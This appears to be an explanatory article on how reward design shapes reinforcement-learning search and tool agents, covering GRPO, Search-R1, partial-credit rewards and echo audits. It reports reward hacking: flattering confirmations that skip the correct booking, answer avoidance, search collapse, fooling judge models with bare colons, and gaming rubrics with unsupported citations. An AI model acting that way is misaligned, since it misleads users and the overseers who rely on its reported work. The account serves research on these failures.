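# How rewards for correctness, task completion and user satisfaction shape language-model agents that use tools, search and ask questions

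## What an agent can do and what it is rewarded for

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the model's harness. These agents search the web, write and run code, and change bookings for customers.

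Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. No one has to specify the right action at each step, so an agent's habits of searching, guessing and asking depend heavily on whether it is rewarded for a correct answer, a completed task or a satisfied user.

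Suppose an airline customer writes "move my Thursday flight to Friday" when there are two Friday flights, one in the morning and one in the evening. The agent can guess and book the morning flight, check whether the customer's past bookings show a preference for evenings, or ask. Guessing is the fastest option but the most likely to be wrong. Checking past bookings takes a little computing time and may not show which flight the customer wants. Asking probably will, but it makes the customer do some of the work.

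### The decision process

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. At each step t the world is in a state s_t. For the airline agent, the state includes the reservation database and the flight the customer has in mind, which is not in any database. The agent receives only an observation o_t, such as the customer's message or a tool's output. It takes an action a_t, the world moves to a new state with probability P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t), and the agent may receive a reward R(s_t, a_t).

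The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability. One complete attempt, from the customer's first message to the agent's last action, is a rollout. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models was a stunted case of the same thing, with one prompt, one response, one score and then the end.

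Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, built a training environment in which a language model with 8 billion parameters generates a task, simulates the user and produces the tools' output. The model works from a description of the user's goal and personality that the agent never sees. The agent starts with the user's opening request, which the designers make vaguer as training goes on, and has to find out the rest.

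Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into text and environment actions. Text is language for a person or a program to interpret, and it does not change the outside world. An environment action either fetches information or changes something. In a language-model agent, it is usually a tool call, a structured request that the harness recognises and executes. For example, looking up past bookings only reads the database, but rebooking writes to it, and a mistaken write may lose the customer a seat. A tool call is retrieval when it returns documents for the model to read as evidence.

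A clarifying question doesn't fit this division well. It is text and doesn't change the database, but the agent asks it for the same reason it runs a search, to learn something about the hidden state before acting. In the environment of Tang and colleagues, a tool call goes to the simulated tool and any other message goes to the simulated user, but the harness adds either reply to the same record, from which the agent picks its next action.

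A database will answer a thousand queries in a row, while a person takes time to reply, may misread the question and may lose patience. But the person has information that no document contains. If this customer has always flown in the morning but can't this Friday because of a dentist's appointment, more searching will only make a morning flight look like the right choice.

### Three kinds of reward

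An outcome reward is a single score for how a rollout ended, and a step reward is a score for one action within it. Zhang and colleagues' formula can include both. Outcome rewards differ in what they measure and in who or what measures it.

| Reward | What earns it | Who or what computes it | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | An answer that agrees with a reference answer or satisfies a judge | A program that compares the two answers, or a language model acting as judge | The agent gives the right times for both Friday flights |
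| Completion | The world in the required state | A program that inspects a database or runs tests on code | The database shows a seat on the evening flight and none on Thursday |
| Satisfaction | A good rating or a favourable reaction | Real users, or a language model that plays the user | The customer clicks thumbs-up |

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest correctness reward, which is 1 if a checking program finds the answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Someone must supply the reference beforehand. Similarly, a completion reward requires the designer of the flight task to decide, before training starts, which Friday flight the customer means.

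A satisfaction reward does not require a reference answer, but it measures only the user's impression of the result. A customer may well click thumbs-up on "Done, you're on Friday's flight" and notice an hour later that the departure time is wrong. That rollout earns the full satisfaction reward but no completion reward. If training then produces more cheerful confirmations but no more correct bookings, the agent is reward hacking, or raising its reward in a way the designers did not intend. An agent can also earn the completion reward but little satisfaction reward, for example by booking the right seat after irritating the customer with four questions.

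Some rewards mix these kinds. Tang and colleagues have no real database to inspect, so they have a language model read the whole rollout and score it −1, 0 or 1. At first the model mainly checks that the agent met the user's intent. As the tasks get harder, it also checks whether the agent used the expected tools correctly, invented facts, made redundant attempts or worked inefficiently. A rollout without a tool call automatically gets a negative score, so an agent that only converses cannot do well even if it asks good questions.

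In an early experiment with real callers, rewarding a system for task completion did not clearly raise user satisfaction. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002, posted online in 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone system that told people about things to do in New Jersey. The system received +1 when it queried its database for exactly the activity, place and time of day in the caller's assignment, and −1 otherwise. A program computed this reward from the call logs. The completion rate rose from 52% in training to 64% with the learned policy, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), though two looser measures of success rose significantly. Callers' average answers to five questions about their experience did not change significantly.

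### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the airline agent has a 0.6 chance of guessing the right flight, and the customer always answers questions clearly. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, guessing gets an average reward of 0.6 and asking gets 1. This reward does nothing to discourage questions, so even an agent with a 0.99 chance of guessing right would score higher by asking.

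Now let failure pay −1 and each question cost 0.1. A guess is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. To get the general rule, write p for the chance of success when guessing, q for the chance of success after asking, S and F for the pay for success and failure, and c for the cost of the question:

- guessing is worth pS + (1 − p)F
- asking is worth qS + (1 − q)F − c

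Subtract the first from the second, and asking comes out ahead when

(q − p)(S − F) > c.

The left side is the expected gain from asking, which is the increase in the chance of success times the difference in reward between success and failure. If a clear answer is guaranteed (q = 1) and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing right is below 0.95 if the reward for failure is −1, and below 0.9 if it is 0. A harsher penalty for failure therefore makes more questions worthwhile. Unclear replies make fewer worthwhile because they raise the chance of success by less. If asking raised it only from 0.6 to 0.65, with failure rewarded at −1, the gain would be 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, the same as the reward lost by asking.

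The same rule applies to searching. If looking up past bookings raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 and reduces the reward by 0.02, it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.58. That is better than guessing but worse than asking, unless asking reduces the reward by more than 0.42, as it might with a customer who has already answered several questions. The rule also assumes that someone replies. In a training environment without a user, asking cannot raise the chance of success, so an agent trained there has a strong incentive to stop asking.

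Khalid, Alikhani and Stone (2020), in *Combining Cognitive Modeling and Reinforcement Learning for Clarification in Dialogue*, trained a system to identify which of three colour patches a player was describing. The system could either pick a patch or ask a question first. A correct pick earned a reward of 0.95 and a wrong one −1. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 for every colour it named, so the penalty was 0.05 for "do you mean lime green?" and 0.15 for a question listing all three patches. In the simpler version, the system could only pick a patch or ask the one-colour question, and it learned from a simulated player that sometimes answered wrongly.

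| Policy, in simulation | Success rate | Average reward | Games in which it asked at its first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.95 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Learned | 0.92 | 0.66 | 30% |

Always asking gave the most correct picks but earned hardly more reward than never asking. The learned policy asked fewer questions, as the reward encouraged, and its success rate was three points lower than that of always asking. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on whether 0.05 is a reasonable penalty for a question, and Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that they made the numbers up as a proof of concept.

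They then tried the systems on 60 crowd workers. Success rates were 0.816 for a hand-written rule that asked whenever its best guess fell below 95% confidence, 0.827 for the simpler learned policy and 0.865 for a learned policy that could choose among three forms of question. None of those differences was statistically significant. The players rated the systems 3.70, 4.33 and 4.66 out of 5, in the same order, and those differences were significant. Users were happier without a clear gain in completed tasks, which is the reverse of NJFun's result. The players also correctly answered only 57% of the one-colour questions, against 76% of those that listed all three patches, so q depends a good deal on how the agent words its question.

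### How a score changes the policy

This arithmetic happens outside the agent. The agent samples actions from its policy and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make actions from high-scoring rollouts more probable and actions from low-scoring ones less probable. The adjustment applies only to the tokens the model wrote, not to the search results or replies it received.

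What counts as a high score depends on the task, since 0.5 may be excellent on a hard request and poor on an easy one. Older methods often train a second network to predict the score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets an advantage:

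advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the customer wants the evening flight. In five rollouts, the agent asks once, earning a reward of 1, and guesses the morning flight four times, earning 0 each time. The mean reward is 0.2, so the difference from the mean is 0.8 for the rollout with the question and −0.2 for each of the others. The squares of these differences add up to 0.8. Dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The rollout with the question therefore has an advantage of 0.8 / 0.4 = +2, and each of the others has −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5. Training raises the probability of every token in the rollout with the question with weight 2 and lowers the probability of every token in the other four with weight 0.5. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the policy, and most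 versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

If all five rollouts score the same, each reward equals the mean, each advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. An agent that guesses wrongly all five times therefore can't learn from the rewards that a question would have helped. Training can reinforce asking only if at least one rollout contains a question.

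Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose all five rollouts succeed on an easy request, but one includes a needless question and receives a penalty of 0.1. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The four rollouts without the question get +0.5 and the one with it gets −2. The 0.1 penalty for a small nuisance therefore produces as strong a push as the difference between success and failure did in the previous example.

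However, a penalty for failure can have no effect on the advantages. If the four zeros in the first group are replaced with −1, the mean becomes −0.6 and the standard deviation 0.8, so the advantages are still +2 and −0.5. When a group has only two different scores, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. A harsher penalty changes the advantages only when the group has a third score, such as 0.9 for a success in which the agent asked a question. The rule for when asking is worthwhile applies to the rewards as the designer wrote them, but an agent trained with GRPO learns from a rescaled version.

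### One score for many actions

The rollout that earned +2 might have contained a look-up of past bookings, a search of the baggage rules, the question, the rebooking and a closing message. Training reinforces all of them equally, although the baggage search did not help the customer. If the agent asks a good question in another rollout but then enters the wrong date in the booking tool, training discourages the question along with the error. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a final reward can rank a successful rollout above failed ones but cannot separate the useful tool calls from the redundant or harmful ones in the same rollout.

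Repetition helps to some extent. If a useless search appears equally often in successes and failures, training encourages it after some rollouts and discourages it after others, and these effects tend to cancel. But this takes many rollouts, and the longer the task, the more actions share the same score. In the general setting of *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent may take any number of turns of thinking, acting and observing before it receives a single reward of 0 or 1.

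This difficulty is usually called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on it in work on language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Many remedies add rewards for individual steps. *TRACE*, for example, divides the rollout at its tool calls and estimates how much each call helped. But each added reward is something else the agent can exploit. If every question earned a bonus, the agent could collect it by asking questions whose answers change nothing. Scoring a question by how much information the reply provides avoids that particular problem.

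### Origins

Researchers on spoken dialogue met most of these problems in the late 1990s. Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and colleagues at AT&T treated a conversation about air travel as a decision process, and had a program learn from simulated users when to ask for a detail, when to query the database and when to end the conversation. NJFun, built by Singh and colleagues, learned from real people. In 311 training calls it chose at random between open and restrictive prompts, and between confirming what it had heard and moving on. Each point in a call was reduced to one of 62 states, so the same state came up often enough to estimate the value of each choice. This way of assigning credit is hard to copy when every transcript is different. The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?", used narrower prompts when that failed, and mostly confirmed what the speech recogniser was unsure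 of. *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues, gave a formula for user satisfaction: performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ). Here κ is task success corrected for chance, each cᵢ is a measure that counts against the agent, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, and N puts them all on a common scale. The weights come from fitting the formula to users' ratings. In a worked example with invented data, the agent that understood its callers less well scored higher because it needed fewer repairs. Khalid and colleagues modelled their colour-patch reward on the same trade-off.

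WebGPT, which OpenAI published in December 2021, was a version of the large language model GPT-3 that searched and quoted web pages through a text browser. It learned first from recordings of people doing the same and then from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its reward was similar to the satisfaction rewards described above. ReAct, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search. It worked mainly by prompting, and van Duijn and colleagues class it among the methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Toolformer, from Meta in early 2023, changed the parameters without reinforcement learning. The model inserted trial tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept for training only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. All three could consult a source of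 information during a task, but none had an action for asking the user what they meant.

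## Search-R1: a search agent rewarded for matching the reference answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to use a search engine while working on a question. The agent received an exact-match reward, which was 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Scoring programs usually ignore capitals and punctuation, but "McComb" does not match "McComb, Mississippi". The agent got no reward for searching or for finding the right page, and no penalty for a useless search. Several later studies changed one part of this design and kept the rest, so there is fairly good evidence on what each part does.

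### One rollout

The agent starts with a question and a prompt that tells it to reason first, allows any number of searches and asks for a short answer at the end. It puts its reasoning, queries and answer between different markers so that the harness can tell them apart. When the agent completes a query, the harness pauses it, looks up the query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the three closest passages to the text. The agent reads them and continues. If it writes neither a proper query nor a proper answer, the harness adds a sentence telling it to rethink. The rollout ends when the agent answers or has taken four actions.

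One of the published examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model that had learned by reinforcement learning without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 agent took four actions:

1. It searched for "Curious fragrance information" and read that the perfume was Britney Spears's.
2. It searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and read that this was McComb, Mississippi.
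3. It searched for "McComb, Mississippi location", although it already had both the city and the state.
4. It answered "McComb, Mississippi" and earned a reward of 1.

Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the agent verifying its conclusion. But just before searching, the agent wrote, "I need to find out which city and state that is," which sounds less like verification. Either way, the reward didn't penalize searches, so it gave the agent no reason to skip this one.

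### Masking the retrieved text

By the end of such a rollout, most of the text may come from Wikipedia, because each query is only a few words long and the harness can add up to 500 tokens of passages after it. If training treated all these tokens alike, it would also change how likely the model is to write the retrieved text, which has little to do with searching well. For example, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write about magnolia and vanilla-infused musk, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to write an accurate biography of Britney Spears.

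Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved text, so the training loss counts only the tokens the model wrote. The penalty for drifting away from the original model also excludes the retrieved tokens. The passages stay in the model's input, so it can still learn to use them.

Jin and colleagues tested masking by training models with and without it. The 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score over seven test sets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with masking and 0.262 without, though it did slightly better without masking on two of the seven sets.

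### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues trained models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They tested the agents on new questions from both collections and on five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The last three, like HotpotQA, contain multi-hop questions, where the agent often needs one fact before it can look up the next.

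The table compares the 7-billion-parameter agent with two alternatives. In the first, one-step retrieval, an untrained model receives passages that match the original question and then answers. The second is a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the agent, but without a search engine.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Average of all seven |
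|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step retrieval | 0.349 | 0.585 | 0.299 | 0.208 | 0.304 |
| Training without search | 0.297 | 0.539 | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.276 |
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.638 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.431 |

Search-R1's average score is 41% higher than that of one-step retrieval. The advantage is small on TriviaQA, where one search often suffices, and large on Bamboogle, where the score doubles. Jin and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train a model that always searches once, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from writing better queries and how much from learning to extract a short answer from a passage.

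For about the first 100 training steps, the agent's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then became longer because it searched more often. The agent wasn't rewarded directly for searching, but rollouts with a useful search presumably ended in a correct answer more often, so training reinforced the queries along with the answer.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, varied the quality of the search engine and found behaviour that fits this explanation. When the search engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching, and its average score was 0.241. With BM25, an older method that matches words rather than meanings, the agent searched more and more, apparently to make up for poor results, and averaged 0.352. With the retriever from the original experiment, it settled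 on a moderate number of searches and averaged 0.430.

### Exact match against partial credit

Exact match gives "McComb" the same 0 as "Houston". Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "McComb", P is 1 and R is 0.5, so the score is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

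Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared three rewards on a model with 0.8 billion parameters: exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shared no word with the reference. They trained the model only on MuSiQue questions, three times with each reward, using a different random seed each time and keeping everything else the same. The nine runs had different lengths, so the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint up to step 180, which all of them reached.

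| Reward | Average exact match on seven test sets | Unfinished rollouts on multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 22.8% |
| Token-F1 | 0.305 | 12.7% |
| Token-F1 with a floor | 0.307 | 5.0% |

All three agents had improved greatly on the untrained model's 0.092. But exact match came last with every seed, even though exact match was also the test. The agents it produced were not worse at answering. Among finished rollouts with two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, against 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with a floor. They more often failed to reach an answer at all, typically because they hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. (The finished rollouts may have been on easier questions for one agent than for another, so those percentages are only a rough guide.)

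The explanation that Jayadas and colleagues propose depends on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose five attempts at the perfume question end as follows:

| How the attempt ends | Exact match | Token-F1 | Token-F1 with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Houston, Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "New Orleans, Louisiana" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Jackson, Mississippi" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
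| "McComb" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under exact match, all five scores are equal, so the agent learns nothing. This should happen often, because a small model rarely gives an exactly correct answer. Under token-F1, "McComb" has an advantage of about +1.49, "Jackson, Mississippi" +0.92 and the other three attempts −0.80 each. The agent can now learn from these attempts, but training also reinforces naming the wrong city in the right state. With the floor, the unfinished attempt has an advantage of −1.05 and the two worthless answers −0.66, so training discourages not finishing more strongly than giving a worthless answer.

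Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often the scores in a group were all equal, so they could not test this explanation directly. Exact match did produce the smallest updates to the model with all three seeds, as they would expect if the model learned nothing from many groups. Larger groups might also solve the problem, since they would be more likely to include a correct answer.

The ranking is uncertain. The study covers one model, one training set and three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, a reward chosen beforehand would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27, and any one of the rewards would do so one time in nine. Jayadas and colleagues also picked the best version of each agent using the same test questions on which they report its score. Exact match may just have been slower to improve, since one of its runs rose from 0.249 at step 180 to 0.318 by step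 310, slightly above the 0.309 for token-F1 with a floor and the same seed.

The number of searches fell during training, whereas in Search-R1 it rose. In the longest token-F1 run, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, while the exact-match agent trained with the same seed still made 6.2. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the token limit acted as a hidden penalty on length. A rollout that hits the limit scores 0, so the agent gains by finishing early if an imperfect answer earns some reward, which it usually doesn't under exact match.

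The scores during training were a poor guide to which agent was best. With one seed, token-F1 with a floor had the highest peak reward of the three (0.358) because it gave 0.1 to well-formatted wrong answers, but it had the lowest peak rate of exact matches (20.5%).

### An agent that stops answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (February 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues repeated the Search-R1 experiment with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and got the opposite result. Agents trained on token-F1 did worse than agents trained on exact match, even when they were tested on token-F1. Training on token-F1 was also less stable. When an agent's score suddenly fell, it also gave an answer in fewer rollouts, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance.

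Token-F1 counts only the words an answer shares with the reference, so a missing answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer like "Houston, Texas" that shares none. An agent that expects to be wrong therefore loses no reward by giving no answer. The reward also doesn't distinguish giving up from rightly declining to answer when the evidence is missing, which is the problem EchoSpec addresses.

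Xu and colleagues treat this tie as the cause of the collapse, but it can't be a full explanation. Exact match has the same tie but did not cause a collapse with the same prompt. A guess also never scores less than no answer and sometimes scores more, so an agent that maximised its reward would always guess. The tie explains why nothing corrected the agent once it began to leave questions unanswered, but not why it began. The failure is also not limited to token-F1, since Xu and colleagues give an example of an agent trained on exact match, with a prompt that required written reasoning, that refused to answer late in training.

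Their correction subtracts two penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 × [no search] − 0.1 × [no answer],

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches and answers "Houston, Texas" gets 0, while one that searches and then stops gets −0.1. An agent that answers from memory also loses 0.1, whether or not it needed to search. (StateAlign, covered later, penalises needless searches instead.)

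| Reward | 7B model: exact match | 7B model: token-F1 | 3B model: exact match | 3B model: token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token-F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The penalties stopped the model from avoiding answers, and the token-F1 reward came out ahead, though on the larger model its lead in exact match is only 0.007. Xu and colleagues combined this reward with a prompt that does not ask for written reasoning and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler training algorithm. The result, which they named Search-R1++, scored 0.442 with the 7-billion-parameter model, against 0.403 for their reproduction of Search-R1. The original paper reported 0.431, so the improvement is much smaller if that figure is the right comparison.

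The choice of algorithm also affected how often the agent searched, even with the same reward. With the exact-match reward, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), used for Search-R1's main results, trained the larger model to search about twice for every question, easy or hard. REINFORCE trained the same model to search once for simple questions and 1.7 times on average for multi-hop questions, with slightly higher overall accuracy.

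### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies disagree about which reward is better, but in both, the reward that did worst also left the agent most prone to ending without an answer. Both also had more completed rollouts when a wrong answer scored 0.1 higher than no answer. It hardly matters whether the 0.1 is a floor for wrong answers or a penalty for missing ones. This leaves the question of why exact match led to missing answers in one study and token-F1 did in the other.

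The training algorithm may be part of the reason. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO, while Xu and colleagues used PPO to compare the rewards. PPO compares each rollout's score with the score that a second network predicts for it. If the network predicts 0.4 and the agent gets 0, the agent can learn from the failure even if every other attempt at the question also failed. Equal scores should therefore be much less of a problem with PPO. They should also be less of a problem for larger models, which match the reference more often.

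This would explain why exact match held up better in the February study, but not why token-F1 collapsed there. Model size doesn't explain the collapse, since token-F1 beat exact match at 7 billion parameters in R1-Searcher, another experiment that Jayadas and colleagues cite. The lack of a floor doesn't explain it either, because their own plain token-F1 reward had no floor and didn't collapse. They leave the question open. Settling it would require training the same models with both rewards and both algorithms, using the same prompt and several seeds, and recording how often the agent answers and how often all the attempts at a question get the same score.

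### Rewarding the search itself

It is hard to tell from the final answer which search was useful, so an obvious improvement is to reward the agent for finding the right passage. Jin and colleagues tried this in a 2025 empirical study. When the agent followed the required format but answered incorrectly, it received an extra 0.1 if the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
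|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Adding a reward for retrieval lowered the average score in three of the four comparisons and barely raised it in the other. Larger retrieval rewards lowered it further. The study suggests that the reward for a correct answer already teaches the agent to write good queries, because a correct answer usually depends on one. The retrieval reward may also push the agent towards passages that happen to contain the right words, making its answers less accurate.

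A reward for correct formatting was more useful for some models. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.303 to 0.389 when training started from the base version, which had not learned to follow instructions. It did little for the larger base model under PPO and lowered the scores of some models that could already follow instructions.

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) doubted that rewarding the final answer teaches an agent to search well. They trained agents with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer, then looked for three faults: not searching, repeating a query and writing an invalid query. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.8% of rollouts with at least one of these faults ended in a correct answer, compared with 52.0% of rollouts without them. Hard questions could cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so the faults may not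 explain the whole gap.

Their method, DeSA, also rewards the agent for finding the reference in its search results, but in a separate first stage of training that ignores its answer. In the second stage, DeSA rewards only correct answers. The share of rollouts with a fault fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and the share in which the agent found the reference rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy improved by 8.0% on the smaller model and 5.6% on a model with 7 billion parameters. DeSA also did better than training on both rewards at once, so the timing may be why it succeeded where the 2025 empirical study did not. When both rewards apply at the same time, an agent can partly make up for a wrong answer by finding the right passage, which it can't do in DeSA's second stage.

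### When searching collapses

An agent that receives random passages has a good reason to stop searching. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a case from October 2026 in which searching stopped although the search engine worked. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters to play all three roles in a team. A Leader divides the question into parts, Searchers look up each part and write reports, and an Answerer reads the reports that the Leader selects. In one version, the Searchers' only reward was for a correct final answer. The table shows how this version did on 1,000 questions as training went on.

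| Training step | Rollouts with a final answer | Rollouts with at least one search | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 98.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 99.6% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 99.5% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 0% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 0% | 19.2% |

In the final test, the team made no searches in 20,000 rollouts, yet the Searchers wrote reports in 99.5% of them. The team's average score was 17.8%, down from 28.6% before training.

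Sun and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One likely contributor is that a Searcher can find the right passage and still get a reward of 0 because the Leader ignores its report or the Answerer makes a mistake. Missing answers may also have contributed, since half of the rollouts at step 300 ended without one, and a Searcher that writes its report immediately leaves fewer steps in which something can go wrong. Almost every rollout then finished, but with a less accurate answer.

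The collapse would have been hard to reverse, because training had no searches left to reinforce. The Leader could still earn a small bonus for rounds in which a Searcher searched, but once no attempt included a search, the bonus was 0 for every attempt and didn't affect GRPO's comparison of them.

A reward for the final answer does not always have this effect. A single Search-R1 agent built on the same model scored 33.4% in the same test. Sun and colleagues' preferred solution was to train a simpler two-role system first, mostly on correct answers, and then use it as a teacher that scores every token the Searchers write. The team trained this way kept searching and scored 38.7%.

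### Judge models and rubrics

Comparing words is a crude way to check even a short answer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors by token-F1, a word-overlap score. The wrong date "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67 against the reference "2 June 1943", while the correct answer "Trojans" scores 0 against "the Trojan side".

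They replaced token-F1 with a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the agent's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The agent they trained this way, which searched the live web, did substantially better than one trained on token-F1. The judge was a cheap model, but it agreed with a more powerful one on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Of the 28 disagreements, the cheap model was wrong in 15 and the more powerful one in 13.

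Even an accurate judge can't make up for a bad reference answer. Wan and colleagues had a language model check their original training questions, and it rejected 62% of them as ambiguous, badly worded or wrongly answered. One question asked where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot. Its only reference answer was Koh Phi Phi, although the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park. An agent that answers with one of the other places is correct but gets a reward of 0.

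Judge models also make mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that these models often accepted an answer consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", even when given the correct answer for comparison. The researchers discovered this when an agent in training began to produce almost nothing but such answers.

The risk is greater when the judge has no reference. As a baseline, Sun and colleagues trained a version of their team in which a judge model decided whether each Searcher's report was adequate. The judge was instructed to check that the report was accurate and well supported, but it was given only the questions and the report, not the passages the Searcher had read, so a plausible fabrication could pass. This team scored 34.6%, about four points less than the one with the teacher.

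A long research report has no short reference answer, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. The reward is the share of criteria the report meets, sometimes with more weight on the important ones. For a report on heat pumps in cold climates, the criteria might be a measured efficiency at −15 °C, a source for that figure and a discussion of backup heating. An agent can exploit the rubric by mentioning every topic likely to be on it or, if the judge never opens the cited pages, by citing a real page that does not support the claim.

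The Allen Institute for AI released DR Tulu, a research agent with 8 billion parameters, in November 2025. The rubrics used to score its reports change during training. A language model compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse, including criteria that penalise tricks the agent has learned. Criteria that every report meets are removed, since they no longer affect the comparison. The changing rubrics are harder to exploit than a fixed checklist, but the new criteria can only penalise tricks that the language model detects.

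## EchoSpec: search agents that may decline to answer

Search-R1 trained its agents on answerable questions, using an unaltered copy of Wikipedia. In real searches, websites copy claims from one another, and some questions have no answer in the documents. *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, November 2026) tests search agents under both conditions. It also describes a way to train them that rewards abstention, which means ending a task by saying that the evidence does not support an answer.

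### Eight copies of a false claim

The audit uses 1,114 multi-hop questions, each with a primary passage in Wikipedia that states the answer. For each question, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote short passages that asserted it without evidence. Yang and colleagues added one, three or eight of these "echoes" to the corpus and left the primary passage in place. As in Search-R1, each search returned three passages. The agent could search up to four times.

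One question asks when the person who had William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, whose Wikipedia article gives the year as 1887, but the eight echoes gave it as 1890. The Search-R1 agent searched once for Flannery, got three echoes back and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

The audit covered five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had no search training, and seven released agents trained by reinforcement learning. With eight echoes in the corpus, the models and agents switched to the false answer on 58 to 73% of the questions they had answered correctly without echoes. Size did not help, since a 32-billion-parameter model switched on 63% and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on 61%. These percentages cover a small part of the 1,114-question test, because without echoes the 7-billion-parameter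 model answered about 200 questions correctly and Search-R1 about 300.

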